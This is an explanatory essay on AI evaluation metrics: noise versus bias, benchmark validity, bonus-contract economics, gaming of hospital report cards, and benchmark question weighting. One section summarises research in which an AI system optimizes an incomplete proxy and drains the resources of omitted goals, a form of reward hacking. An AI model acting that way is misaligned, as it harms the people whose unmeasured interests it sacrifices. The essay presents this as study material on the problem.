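# Choosing evaluation metrics for AI systems: noisy measures of the right thing and precise measures of the wrong thing

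## What makes a measure noisy, and what makes it misaligned

An evaluation metric for an AI system is a number people use to judge how well the system works or how much harm it could do. Companies use these numbers to steer development and advertise their products, and buyers and public authorities consult them before trusting a system. The numbers can mislead in two ways. A score may change each time someone repeats the test, or it may stay the same and still be wrong about the thing that matters. Evaluators can often reduce one fault only by accepting more of the other, because the tests closest to real use tend to need people, time and money, and so yield few data points.

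Suppose a health service wants to know whether a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce writing, and the basis of most chatbots) would help people at home work out what is wrong with them. The service could give the model a written case, ask which conditions might explain it, and cheaply repeat this hundreds of times. Or it could recruit members of the public, give each of them the case, let them question the chatbot, and record what they conclude. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test, using ten cases written by doctors and three models from 2024. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and were outperformed by a control group, most of whom used search engines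 or trusted websites.

The human trial had 1,298 participants and collected 600 responses per group. Another trial of that size would typically differ from the first by about two points, which is small compared with the 60-point gap. The other automated tests didn't predict the human results either. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical licensing questions on the same conditions, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where human results were below 20%. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the cases in which the simulated patients found a relevant condition were unrelated to the cases in which people did.

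### The terms

The target is what the evaluator cares about, in this case how often a person using a chatbot works out what may be wrong. The metric, or measure, is the number the evaluator records. It is a proxy when it stands in for a target that is slow, costly or noisy to measure. Noise is variation in a metric that would average out over repeated measurement. Misalignment is a systematic gap between metric and target that more data of the same kind does not remove. The term here describes the metric, not an AI system's goals. Putting the ten cases to the models a million times would make the 94.9% figure more precise but bring it no closer to 34.5%. Statisticians call the size of this gap bias. The human trial probably has some bias too, because its participants read about a headache rather than having one.

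Psychological and educational testing has an older pair of words, reliability and validity, which Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook, carry over to AI. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the systems and would survive a rerun:

reliability = σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

In a worked example, scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90. The typical error on one score is then 5 × √0.10, or about 1.6 points, so two systems that differ by less than about 3 points could easily swap places on a rerun. Validity concerns whether the scores support the conclusion someone draws from them, so the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another.

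Noise lowers reliability, and misalignment damages validity. Despite its name, the "true score" in the formula is only the average over imagined repetitions of the test, so it includes any constant bias. Truong and Koyejo imagine a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. Its two halves agree almost perfectly, which makes it highly reliable. But the top scorers are the models that had the site in their training data, so the benchmark measures memory rather than coding ability.

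Whether an error counts as noise or as bias can also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Language models that compare two answers tend to pick the one shown first, or, for some graders, the one shown last. If one system's answers always appear first, this tendency biases the result, and adding more comparisons doesn't remove the bias. Showing each pair in both orders cancels it. Similarly, a single fixed prompt template may favour one system however many times the test is run. Choosing at random among many templates turns much of that advantage into noise, which the evaluator can average away.

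### Adding the two errors together

Mean squared error puts noise and bias on one scale. Let T be the target and M the average of n independent trials, each with variance σ², and suppose that M centres on T + b, where b is the bias. The error M − T is then the sum of a random part, which averages zero, and the constant b. Squaring the sum and taking the average removes the cross term, which leaves

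mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

More trials shrink only σ²/n.

Suppose an evaluator can estimate a pass rate either by running trials or by using a noiseless metric that is off by 5 percentage points. Each trial scores 1 or 0, so if the true rate is p, the variance per trial is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25. At that rate, the average of n trials is an unbiased estimate with an expected squared error of 0.25/n. The noiseless metric has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, which the trials match at n = 100. An evaluator who can run only 40 trials should therefore use the noiseless metric, and one who can run 400 should run the trials.

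The break-even number of trials is p(1 − p)/b², so it falls with the square of the bias. Near a 50% pass rate, a noiseless metric that is off by 1 point is as accurate as 2,500 unbiased trials, and one that is off by 10 points is as accurate as 25. In the medical example, the break-even point is below one trial, because a bias of 60 points squares to 0.36, while a single yes-or-no response at a rate of 34.5% has a variance of about 0.23. If the human trial is the target, one randomly chosen participant would have been a better guide to it, by this criterion, than the models' solo results.

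*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey run through Facebook that drew about 250,000 responses a week on whether American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 points too high, which made it no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people (the formula above gives about 9). A more carefully sampled survey with roughly 1,000 respondents a week stayed close to the true rate. The figure of 10 is the Facebook survey's effective sample size, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. The margin of error usually reported with a survey or benchmark score reflects only σ²/n, so the Facebook survey looked very precise.

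An evaluator can compute σ²/n from the trials but seldom knows b, because finding it requires a trusted measurement of the target. Evaluators can sometimes estimate b from past data, as the product experiments at internet companies discussed later show. Mean squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, which may not suit someone testing for danger.

### Rankings and levels

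Often nobody needs the level of a score, only which of two systems is better. The error in the difference between systems A and B, tested separately with n trials each, is

(b_A − b_B)² + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/n

A bias that both systems share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If a test raises every system's score by 20 points, each score is badly wrong but the ranking is right, and no number of noisy, unbiased trials will improve that ranking. Differential bias, a systematic error that differs between the systems, remains in the formula. When pass rates are near 50%, a noiseless test that favours A over B by 5 points measures the difference between them as accurately as 200 unbiased trials of each.

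In Bean and colleagues' study, Llama 3 alone named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases and Command R+ in 90.8%. In conversation with participants, Llama 3 mentioned one in 67.0% of cases and Command R+ in 73.2%. The margins of error, about 6 points, leave the order in conversation uncertain. But the solo test overstated Llama 3's performance in conversation by 32 points and Command R+'s by under 18, a difference that noise does not easily explain.

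The best-known evidence that a ranking can hold even when the scores change comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 pictures by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions for checking the labels. When they tested old and new classifiers on these pictures, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than the sampling error of about 1 point.

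The order of the models barely changed. Accuracy on the new test followed a straight line, 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, and any rising line preserves a ranking even if some models lose more accuracy than others. Some nearly tied models did change places. The model that ranked first on the old test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new test.

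The drop is better explained by how the testers chose pictures than by years of tuning against the same test, the conventional explanation in machine learning. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but Recht and colleagues found that they lost slightly less than the others. For each candidate photograph, the testers knew what share of workers had agreed that it showed the object in question. Scores fell by an average of 11.8 points when the testers matched the original collection's level of agreement, but rose by an average of 2.1 points when they took only the pictures with the highest agreement. All the labels were correct in both versions, yet this choice moved scores by about as much as the whole spread between the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the boom.

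The ImageNet result does not show that rankings are generally safe. Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, calls it a proof of possibility. It covers a new and somewhat harder sample of the same task, but not developers who prepare for the test to different degrees. Koyejo cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), who found that uneven training on the test task distorts comparisons between model families, which is differential bias by definition.

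Rankings also depend on aggregation weights, which set how much each item or test counts toward a combined score. Bean and colleagues scored the models on naming conditions and on choosing the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Working alone, GPT-4o got 94.7% on conditions and 64.7% on care, and Llama 3 got 99.2% and 48.8%. With equal weights, GPT-4o leads by almost 6 points, but Llama 3 leads if conditions carry more than about 78% of the weight. More trials cannot settle which ranking to publish, because the choice of weights depends on a view about what matters to patients.

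### Guiding development and certifying readiness

Koyejo uses the difference between ranking and level to explain why arguments about whether benchmarks are any good are so unproductive. A developer (the party whose system is scored) mostly wants to know whether the latest change was an improvement, while a regulator or a hospital wants to know whether the system is good enough to deploy. Evaluation theory has long called the first purpose formative and the second summative. Koyejo complains that people reuse scores produced to guide development as proof that a system is good enough, without checking that the scores can support that conclusion.

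Interviews with practitioners support the same conclusion. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Everyone used the scores to compare systems with each other. Researchers were largely content with that, and one said that a paper won't get published if its method fails to beat the benchmark. Product and policy people wanted to know how capable a system was in absolute terms, and they generally didn't trust benchmarks to measure that, even ones built in-house. A software developer said of decisions based on benchmark scores, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch". The sample was small, mostly male and partly recruited through referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of how practitioners reason than of how common each view is.

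A certifier and a developer comparing two versions of a system can tolerate different errors. Suppose a system must pass 80% of cases to be approved, and its real rate is 77%. A noiseless test that overstates every system's rate by 5 points will lead the certifier to approve it every time, although the same test would rank it perfectly against its rivals. With an unbiased test, the certifier will approve it roughly one time in four after 100 trials and about one time in a hundred after 1,000. The certifier therefore needs a small bias above all, and enough trials to leave a margin around the threshold. The developer can tolerate a large bias if it affects both versions equally. Noise can mislead the developer too, but it usually wastes only a round of training, and the next test may correct the mistake. When a certifier is wrong, the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement,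 and Koyejo adds that a regulator often cannot try the system out first as a company can.

Hardy and colleagues also found that a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to rule it in. This makes sense if benchmarks are usually easier than real use. A chatbot that cannot name a medical condition from a complete written case is unlikely to name it from a worried person's partial description, but one that succeeds on the written case may still fail with the partial description.

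The analysis so far treats the bias as fixed, but it may change once developers care about the score. The important property is then congruence, the degree to which effort that raises the metric also raises the target. Economists call a lack of congruence distortion. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. Teaching a chatbot to ask better questions might help such people a good deal, but it would not raise its score on exam questions that supply all the facts at once, so a developer rewarded for exam scores would sensibly work on something else. Goodhart's law is the general warning that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people have a reason to raise the measure itself. Mean squared error cannot show how far that will go, so a metric that steers effort also has to be analyzed for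 how developers will respond to it. Economists first developed this kind of analysis for bonuses and performance pay.

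## Bonuses and hospital report cards: how economists weigh distortion against noise

An employer who pays bonuses has much the same problem as someone choosing a benchmark. A salesperson's monthly sales are easy to count, but they don't measure whether customers will come back. The company's profits a few years later are closer to what the employer cares about, but they depend mostly on things outside the salesperson's control. The standard economic theory of bonuses covered only this kind of luck. It assumed that a worker does one kind of work, the employer sees a noisy result, and a bonus increases effort but makes the worker's income uncertain. Workers who dislike uncertainty want compensation for it, so the noisier the result, the smaller the best bonus.

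Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker with several tasks, so that a bonus also shifts the worker's attention from one task to another. Their leading example was the US debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents expected teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output, which the one-task theory could not explain.

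George Baker (1992) similarly concluded that when an employer can reward only an imperfect proxy, workers misdirect their effort, so the best bonus is weaker than the one-task theory recommends. Feltham and Xie (1994) built this idea into a model that allows several metrics and can be solved exactly. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, then described each metric by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk. An employer can use these numbers to calculate how much noise to accept for a metric that is closer to the target.

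### One metric

The derivation here follows Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*. A worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, and the list of these efforts is a = (a₁, a₂, …). A unit of effort on task i adds fᵢ to the target and gᵢ to the metric. Writing f·a for f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, the target is f·a and the metric is g·a plus noise, which averages zero and has variance s. Effort costs the worker ½a·a, so each extra unit on a task is more tiring than the last. The employer pays a fixed wage plus b times the metric. (In this model b is the bonus rate and has nothing to do with bias.)

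On task i the worker earns bgᵢaᵢ in bonus and bears a cost of ½aᵢ². The difference is largest when aᵢ = bgᵢ, so the worker's effort is

a = bg

The target's weights f do not appear in this formula. The worker follows the metric, and the employer controls only how hard.

The bonus has a variance of b²s. A worker with risk aversion r dislikes this as much as a certain loss of ½rb²s, which the employer has to make up in the fixed wage. The surplus that the two of them share is the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk:

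surplus = b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g + rs)

This is largest when

b = f·g / (g·g + rs)

and its value is then ½(f·g)²/(g·g + rs).

If the employer could simply order the right efforts, the best choice would be a = f, which gives a surplus of ½f·f. Economists call this the first best. Dividing the two surpluses gives

surplus = first best × cos²θ × g·g / (g·g + rs)

where θ is the angle between f and g. The angle is zero when the metric weights the tasks in the same proportions as the target does, and 90 degrees when effort on the metric does nothing for the target. So cos²θ is the share of the first best that survives distortion, and the last factor is the share that survives noise.

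Take a noiseless metric at an angle θ to the target, and a congruent metric with noise. The noiseless one keeps cos²θ of the first best, which equals 1/(1 + tan²θ). The congruent one keeps 1/(1 + rs/(g·g)). The congruent metric is therefore better when

rs/(g·g) < tan²θ

This resembles the earlier comparison of squared bias with variance, except that the worker's dislike of risk now scales the noise. A noiseless metric at an angle of 10 degrees loses only 3% of the first best, so even slight noise can make a congruent metric the worse choice. The loss rises to 25% at 30 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees. More trials shrink s, so a congruent metric averaged over enough of them will outperform any distorted one.

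A metric can be distorted because it leaves out a task that matters or because it includes one that doesn't. Suppose the target counts two tasks equally and a noiseless metric records only one of them. The angle is 45 degrees and half the first best is lost, but the best bonus rate is still 1, because all the effort the bonus encourages is useful. Now suppose that only one task matters and the metric also rises when the worker does something useless, such as memorizing test answers. The angle and the loss are the same, but the best bonus rate falls to ½, because half the effort the bonus encourages goes into gaming. An evaluator who knows only the angle therefore can't tell whether to keep rewarding the metric strongly or to reward it less.

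### Two metrics together

An employer with a precise metric and a congruent one can use both. In this example, the two tasks matter equally, so f = (1, 1). The precise metric records only the first task, so g = (1, 0), and has no noise. The congruent metric records both tasks, so g = (1, 1), but it is noisy, with a variance such that rs = 1.

| What the employer rewards | Best bonus rate | Effort on the two tasks | Surplus |
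|---|---|---|---|
| Precise metric | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Noisy metric | 2/3 | 2/3 and 2/3 | 0.667 |
| Both metrics | 1/2 on each | 1 and 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Effort itself (first best) | none needed | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The noisy metric beats the precise one, as the break-even rule predicts, because rs/(g·g) is ½ and tan²θ is 1. The noise would have to double for them to tie. The best scheme uses both metrics, even though the precise one doesn't measure the second task. Only the noisy metric can encourage that task, but the cost of risk grows with the square of its bonus rate, so the best rate is ½. That rate alone would also give the first task only half its full reward. The precise metric supplies the other half without adding risk.

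The resulting mixture is deliberately distorted, rewarding the first task twice as much as the second although the two are equally valuable. Its cos²θ is 0.9, against 1 for the noisy metric alone, but the share left after noise rises from 0.667 to 0.833. The same kind of calculation gives a weight for each question when hundreds of test questions replace the two metrics.

Even under the best pay scheme, workers do too little of the task that is hard to measure. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) describes this as a systematic bias in the pay schemes that theory recommends, and adds that raising the bonus for the poorly measured work would make gaming worse. It recommends choosing a different manager instead. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, likewise find that investors may do better with a manager biased towards the activity with the worse measure,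 even if that manager does not share their preferences. This remedy requires a way to find out what candidates care about.

### Who sets the bonus rate

In the model, the employer chooses b, but the publisher of an AI benchmark usually doesn't, because a developer's reward for a higher score comes from customers, investors and the press. The same can happen in schools. Some don't pay teachers by standardized test results, which in principle protects the tests from gaming. But Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers may teach to the test anyway, since good results suggest talent and can lead to a raise or a better class later.

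In the surplus formula, the surplus rises from zero as b increases, peaks at the best rate and returns to zero at twice that rate. At higher rates, everyone as a group would be better off without the metric. A published score that gets too much attention can therefore do damage even if it correlates well with the target and has little noise.

In practice, rewards are seldom proportional to scores, either. A regulator's pass mark gives a developer nothing for improvement above the threshold, and a leaderboard rewards rank. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that proportional pay is best when a worker adjusts effort continuously and can see the results so far, but that result doesn't obviously apply to a test that a developer takes once. The formulas are better for working out which way a reward shifts effort than for predicting how much.

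### What happened when states published surgeons' results

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries. The cards showed how the patients of particular hospitals or surgeons had fared. They were meant to help patients choose and to give hospitals a reason to improve, but they also gave hospitals a reason to turn away patients who were likely to die.

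Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, measured the net effect of report cards. They used national records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, so they could compare states that had report cards with states that did not. They also looked at patients at risk of needing cardiac surgery, whether or not they had it. If they had looked only at operations, a hospital that refused its sickest patients would have seemed to improve.

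Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards led hospitals to select their patients, but also that patients and hospitals became better matched. The harm from selection outweighed the benefit of better matching. Treatment used more resources and outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients, and they concluded that the cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run. According to a University of Bristol summary of the paper, hospitals gave severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and instead used less effective therapies that the cards did not cover.

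Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores* (2012) notes that patients choose hospitals while hospitals choose patients, which makes it hard to show that a hospital caused a change in its own patients. This objection is strong against studies that compare hospitals, but weaker against Dranove and colleagues' main result, because moving patients between hospitals does not by itself explain why patients at risk did worse overall. Their study is less conclusive about the long run, because surgeons can start declining cases immediately, while improving surgical technique and closing bad programmes take years.

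From this study and one by Chen and Meinecke, Healthcare Economist also concludes that report cards affect quality and patient selection only when the public can see them. In the model's terms, publication raised b, which increased both the useful and the harmful responses.

To see how bad the incentive can be, suppose a hospital sees 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients. Surgery raises survival from 96% to 98% among the mildly ill, and from 50% to 80% among the severely ill. If the hospital operates on everyone, 178 of the 200 survive, and its published surgical survival rate is 89%. If it operates only on the mildly ill, the published rate rises to 98%, but 30 more of the severely ill die. Those are 30 of the 32 patients whom surgery would have saved. For the task of operating on severe cases, f is large and g is negative. This is worse than leaving the task out of the metric, because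 the metric gives the hospital a reason to avoid it.

Report cards usually adjust for how sick the patients are, which reduces this temptation. But a surgeon can see frailty that the records omit, and can still decline patients who are riskier than the adjustment accounts for.

### Outcomes relative to a baseline

Wang, Bates, Aronow and Jordan have proposed replacing average outcomes with outcomes relative to an estimated baseline, so that effort that raises the score also raises the target. For surgery, the baseline is how the same patients would have fared without the operation. In the made-up hospital, about 146 of the 200 patients would have survived untreated and 178 survive after surgery, so the hospital scores 32, compared with 2 if it refuses the severe cases.

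The score has to be a total. If the publisher divided it by the number of operations, the hospital would get 16 points for treating everyone and 30 for treating only the severe cases. It would then have a reason to stop operating on the mildly ill, two of whom would die if it did.

Subtracting a baseline makes the metric noisier because the baseline is itself an estimate. Among 100 severely ill patients with a true survival rate of 80%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4 points. If statisticians estimate the baseline from 100 similar patients who had no surgery and survive at a rate of 50%, that estimate has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 points. Pooling 10,000 such patients without surgery from many hospitals reduces the baseline's standard error to half a point and removes nearly all the extra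 noise.

Pooling does not help if the untreated patients differ from the treated ones. Surgeons tend not to operate on the frailest patients, and if only 40% of these survive, the estimated benefit of surgery rises from 30 points to 40. Hospitals with many severe cases then look better than they are, so the error is also a differential bias. Assigning treatment at random avoids the problem. Randomization would be unacceptable for surgery that doctors already know works, but it is often feasible for software. The control group in Bean and colleagues' chatbot trial provided this kind of baseline.

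### Tasks that differ in cost

The cosine formula assumes that every task is equally difficult. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, drops this assumption and compares metrics with the same signal-noise ratio, g·g/s. He proves that the congruent metric is the best of these when tasks are equally difficult, which other economists had taken for granted. When difficulty differs, the best metric generally puts extra weight on the easier task, and it can even be almost at right angles to the target.

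The result holds up in a small example. Let both tasks be equally valuable, let the first cost four times as much as the second for the same effort, and set both the risk aversion and the signal-noise ratio at 1. The congruent metric (1, 1) then produces a surplus of 0.240. The distorted metric (0.4, 1) produces 0.275, which is the most that any metric with that ratio can achieve. (One formula in the paper is upside down: in Schnedler's two-task illustration, the printed ratio of weights favours the task with the higher cost, contrary to his general result and his own explanation. The general result is correct.)

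Schnedler attributes this result to the signal-noise ratio rather than to congruence. The ratio gives equal weight to a metric's sensitivity to each task, while a worker responds more on tasks where effort is easier. The metric (0.4, 1) gets more effort per unit of risk, although its signal-noise ratio is the same. When Schnedler adjusts the ratio for how hard each task is and compares metrics with equal adjusted ratios, the congruent metric is again the best.

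Budde shows that the measure of congruence also needs adjusting, because it should reflect how close the resulting efforts are to the best ones. In his example the tasks are complements, so work on one makes the other easier. The target depends only on the first task, one metric records only that task, and a second metric records both. Judged by its angle to the target, the second metric achieves only half of the first-best surplus. After Budde accounts for how the tasks help each other, it achieves three quarters, and a sufficiently risk-averse worker produces more surplus with it than with the first, congruent metric.

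When the tasks are independent and effort on task i costs ½cᵢaᵢ², dividing fᵢ and gᵢ by √cᵢ makes all the earlier formulas valid again. This correction can change which metric is better. In the two-task example with rs = 1, if the second task, which the precise metric omits, becomes four times as costly, the precise metric achieves 80% of the first best and the noisy one 56%. If the first task becomes four times as costly instead, the precise metric achieves only 20%. Omitting a task does little damage when the task is so costly that even an ideal worker would do little of it.

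Using these formulas therefore requires knowing how hard the worker finds each task as well as what the employer wants, and Schnedler observes that workers have good reason to misstate how hard their tasks are. AI evaluators face the same difficulty with developers. A developer with a large staff of expert writers will find different improvements easier than one with a large supply of computing power. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, shows that the ranking of metrics can depend on the worker's skills. An evaluator who publishes one score for all developers may therefore have no metric that is best for all of them.

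### If nobody minds the risk

A large developer may care little about the luck in any one test score. In the model, this means setting r to zero, which removes noise from the surplus. The best bonus rate is then the length of f divided by the length of g, times cos θ (Gibbons and Kaplan 2015). A congruent metric achieves the first-best surplus however noisy it is. In the two-task example, the employer would reward the noisy metric at a rate of 1 and ignore the precise one, for a surplus of 1. The precise metric used alone would still yield 0.5, because indifference to risk doesn't reduce distortion. The model covers only how a metric affects effort, and noise still matters to anyone who uses the score to choose between systems.

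Holmstrom and Milgrom also note that waste from gaming can replace risk in the calculation. Suppose a developer can inflate the metric by m at a cost of m²/2k, where a larger k means inflation is easier. The developer inflates it by bk and wastes ½b²k. This is the same expression as the cost of risk, with k in place of rs, so the best bonus rate is the same for a risk-neutral developer who can cheat a little as for an honest developer who dislikes risk. Evaluators can reduce k by keeping the test questions secret.

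### When a precise metric is worse than none

In the model so far, a worker does none of a task that earns no reward, and a precise but incomplete metric is still better than nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that this depends on the worker having no other reason to do the task. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job is finished on time but not the builder's attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder will willingly work a certain number of hours for a fixed price and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and detail.

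With a fixed price, the owner can ask the builder to divide the hours sensibly between speed and detail, and the builder will do so. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the owner can measure punctuality perfectly.

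The builder is an extreme case, because each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other, and the neglected task is indispensable. In the milder version that Holmstrom and Milgrom apply to teachers, the best reward for a precisely measured task is its value minus the value of whatever it displaces. If basic skills and higher thinking are equally valuable, and each extra hour on basic skills takes 0.6 of an hour from higher thinking, the best reward for basic skills is 0.4 of their value. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, the best reward is more than their full value.

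Some evidence from business fits this account. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on why electronics firms employ their own salespeople in some districts and use independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure individual sales. Fast-food chains show a similar pattern. Franchise owners keep at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Neither pattern proves the theory, since firms that own their outlets may differ in other ways from firms that don't.

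*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the same danger for AI systems that pursue a fixed objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources. The system keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can, and it can do so by taking resources from the attributes that the proxy omits.

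They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two start at 7 each, so the true total is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly to revenue and engagement, all four scores reach 5 and the total rises to 20. But the proxy can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are each at about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, while the proxy has risen from 2 to 14.1.

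Under stronger conditions the loss has no limit. The proxy must stay fixed while the system optimizes it fully, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. It must also be true that moving the world too far in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or worse than any standard one might set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without this last condition the guarantee of unlimited harm fails. The condition holds, for instance, if the following are all true:

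- The benefit from an extra unit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.
- Benefits and resource costs both add up separately across attributes.
- Another unit of any attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

The recommendation example has a milder outcome because squares are smallest at zero, so driving well-being below zero would free nothing more for revenue.

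Under these conditions, a precise but incomplete metric becomes harmful rather than just wasteful. If the omitted qualities don't compete with the measured ones, or can't fall far, optimizing the metric only neglects them. If they compete and can fall far, stronger optimization does more damage, so a metric that was harmless for a weak system may be harmful for a strong one. The break-even rule with tan²θ can't capture this because it assumes that the effects of effort stay proportional to the effort.

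Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain on a suitably defined proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what matters. The other is to revise the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that would currently benefit most from extra resources. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. In the recommendation example, the designers should start with revenue and engagement and stop when all four scores reach 5. To know when to stop, they would have to measure diversity and well-being from time to time, but those measurements could probably be much noisier than those they use for daily training.

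## Reweighting the questions in a language-model benchmark

Most benchmarks report a plain average, which counts every question equally. Indexes that combine several benchmarks often weight them equally too. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index for AI in healthcare, gives each of its five benchmarks a weight of 20%. A developer who gets the same credit for every question will work on whichever ones are easiest to improve on, whether or not they matter much.

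In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) asked how an evaluator should weight benchmark questions if developers respond to the weights. They adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of bonuses, replacing the employer's metrics with benchmark questions, and then examined the questions in an existing collection of tests.

### The game between evaluator and developer

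The evaluator first publishes a weight for each question. The developer then decides how much to spend on pretraining, in which the model learns from large amounts of text; on supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers; and on reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and earns a reward for getting them right.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The scores on the individual questions |
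| v | The evaluator's weights, so the published score is v·y |
| a | The developer's effort on each kind of training |
| A | How much a unit of each kind of training raises each score |
| C | How costly effort is, with a total cost of ½a·Ca |
| Σ | The variance of the noise in each score, and how the noise in different scores moves together |
| r | The developer's aversion to risk |
| w | The value to society of a higher score on each question |

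The scores are y = Aa plus noise. A developer who wants a high published score, but dislikes cost and uncertainty, will choose the effort

a = C⁻¹Aᵀv

Here Aᵀv adds up how much each kind of training contributes to the weighted score, and C⁻¹ adjusts for cost (the exponent −1 is the matrix version of division). The expected scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ is what Haupt and colleagues call improvability. The entry of M for a single question is large when training raises the score on that question at low cost, and the entry for a pair of questions is large when the same training raises both scores.

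Society gains w·Mv from the better scores. Against this stand the cost of training, ½v·Mv, and the developer's discomfort with risk, ½r(v·Σv). The difference is largest when

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

For a single question with improvability x and noise variance s, this becomes

v* = xw/(x + rs)

which is the one-metric bonus formula in a different notation.

Suppose two questions are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, so w = 1 and x = 1 for both, and each needs its own kind of training. Let r = 1, and let the noise variance be 0.25 for one question and 4 for the other. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the surplus is 0.5. If the evaluator uses equal weights, the best weight is 0.32 for each question, and the surplus falls to 0.32.

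If one kind of training improves performance on both questions, the best weights change to about 1.52 for the precise question and 0.10 for the noisy one. The precise question's weight exceeds its value because rewarding it also encourages the training that improves performance on the noisy one. Even if the precise question had no value, it would get a weight of 0.76, and the valuable but noisy question would get only 0.05. An evaluator therefore needs to know what else the same training improves before weighting a question by its value alone or dropping it because it seems pointless.

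### What workers want from AI

Haupt and colleagues examined tests from OLMES, a standard set of multiple-choice benchmarks. It includes MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Other parts cover science, common sense and mathematics.

Haupt and colleagues estimated w from the workers' point of view, using data from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). For that paper, Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do each task for them completely, and how much collaboration between person and system the task would need. Haupt and colleagues grouped the tasks into 24 broad mental activities, such as analyzing data or scheduling work, from a US government catalogue of occupations.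 For automation, an activity's value was the share of its tasks with an average rating of at least 3.5. They calculated a similar share for augmentation, meaning AI that works alongside a person.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 then chose the five activities most relevant to each question. The question's value was the sum of those activities' shares, with the first counted in full, the second at one half, the third at one third, and so on. The questions drew mostly on getting and processing information, analyzing data and making decisions. Only 6% of the weight under automation fell on activities where workers favoured AI in both modes, and 27–29% fell on activities where they favoured it in neither. When two people labelled 28 of the questions themselves, they put 8.5% and 10.2% in the favoured group, compared with the model's 4.4% on the same questions. The true share may therefore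 be somewhat higher than 6%, but it is still small.

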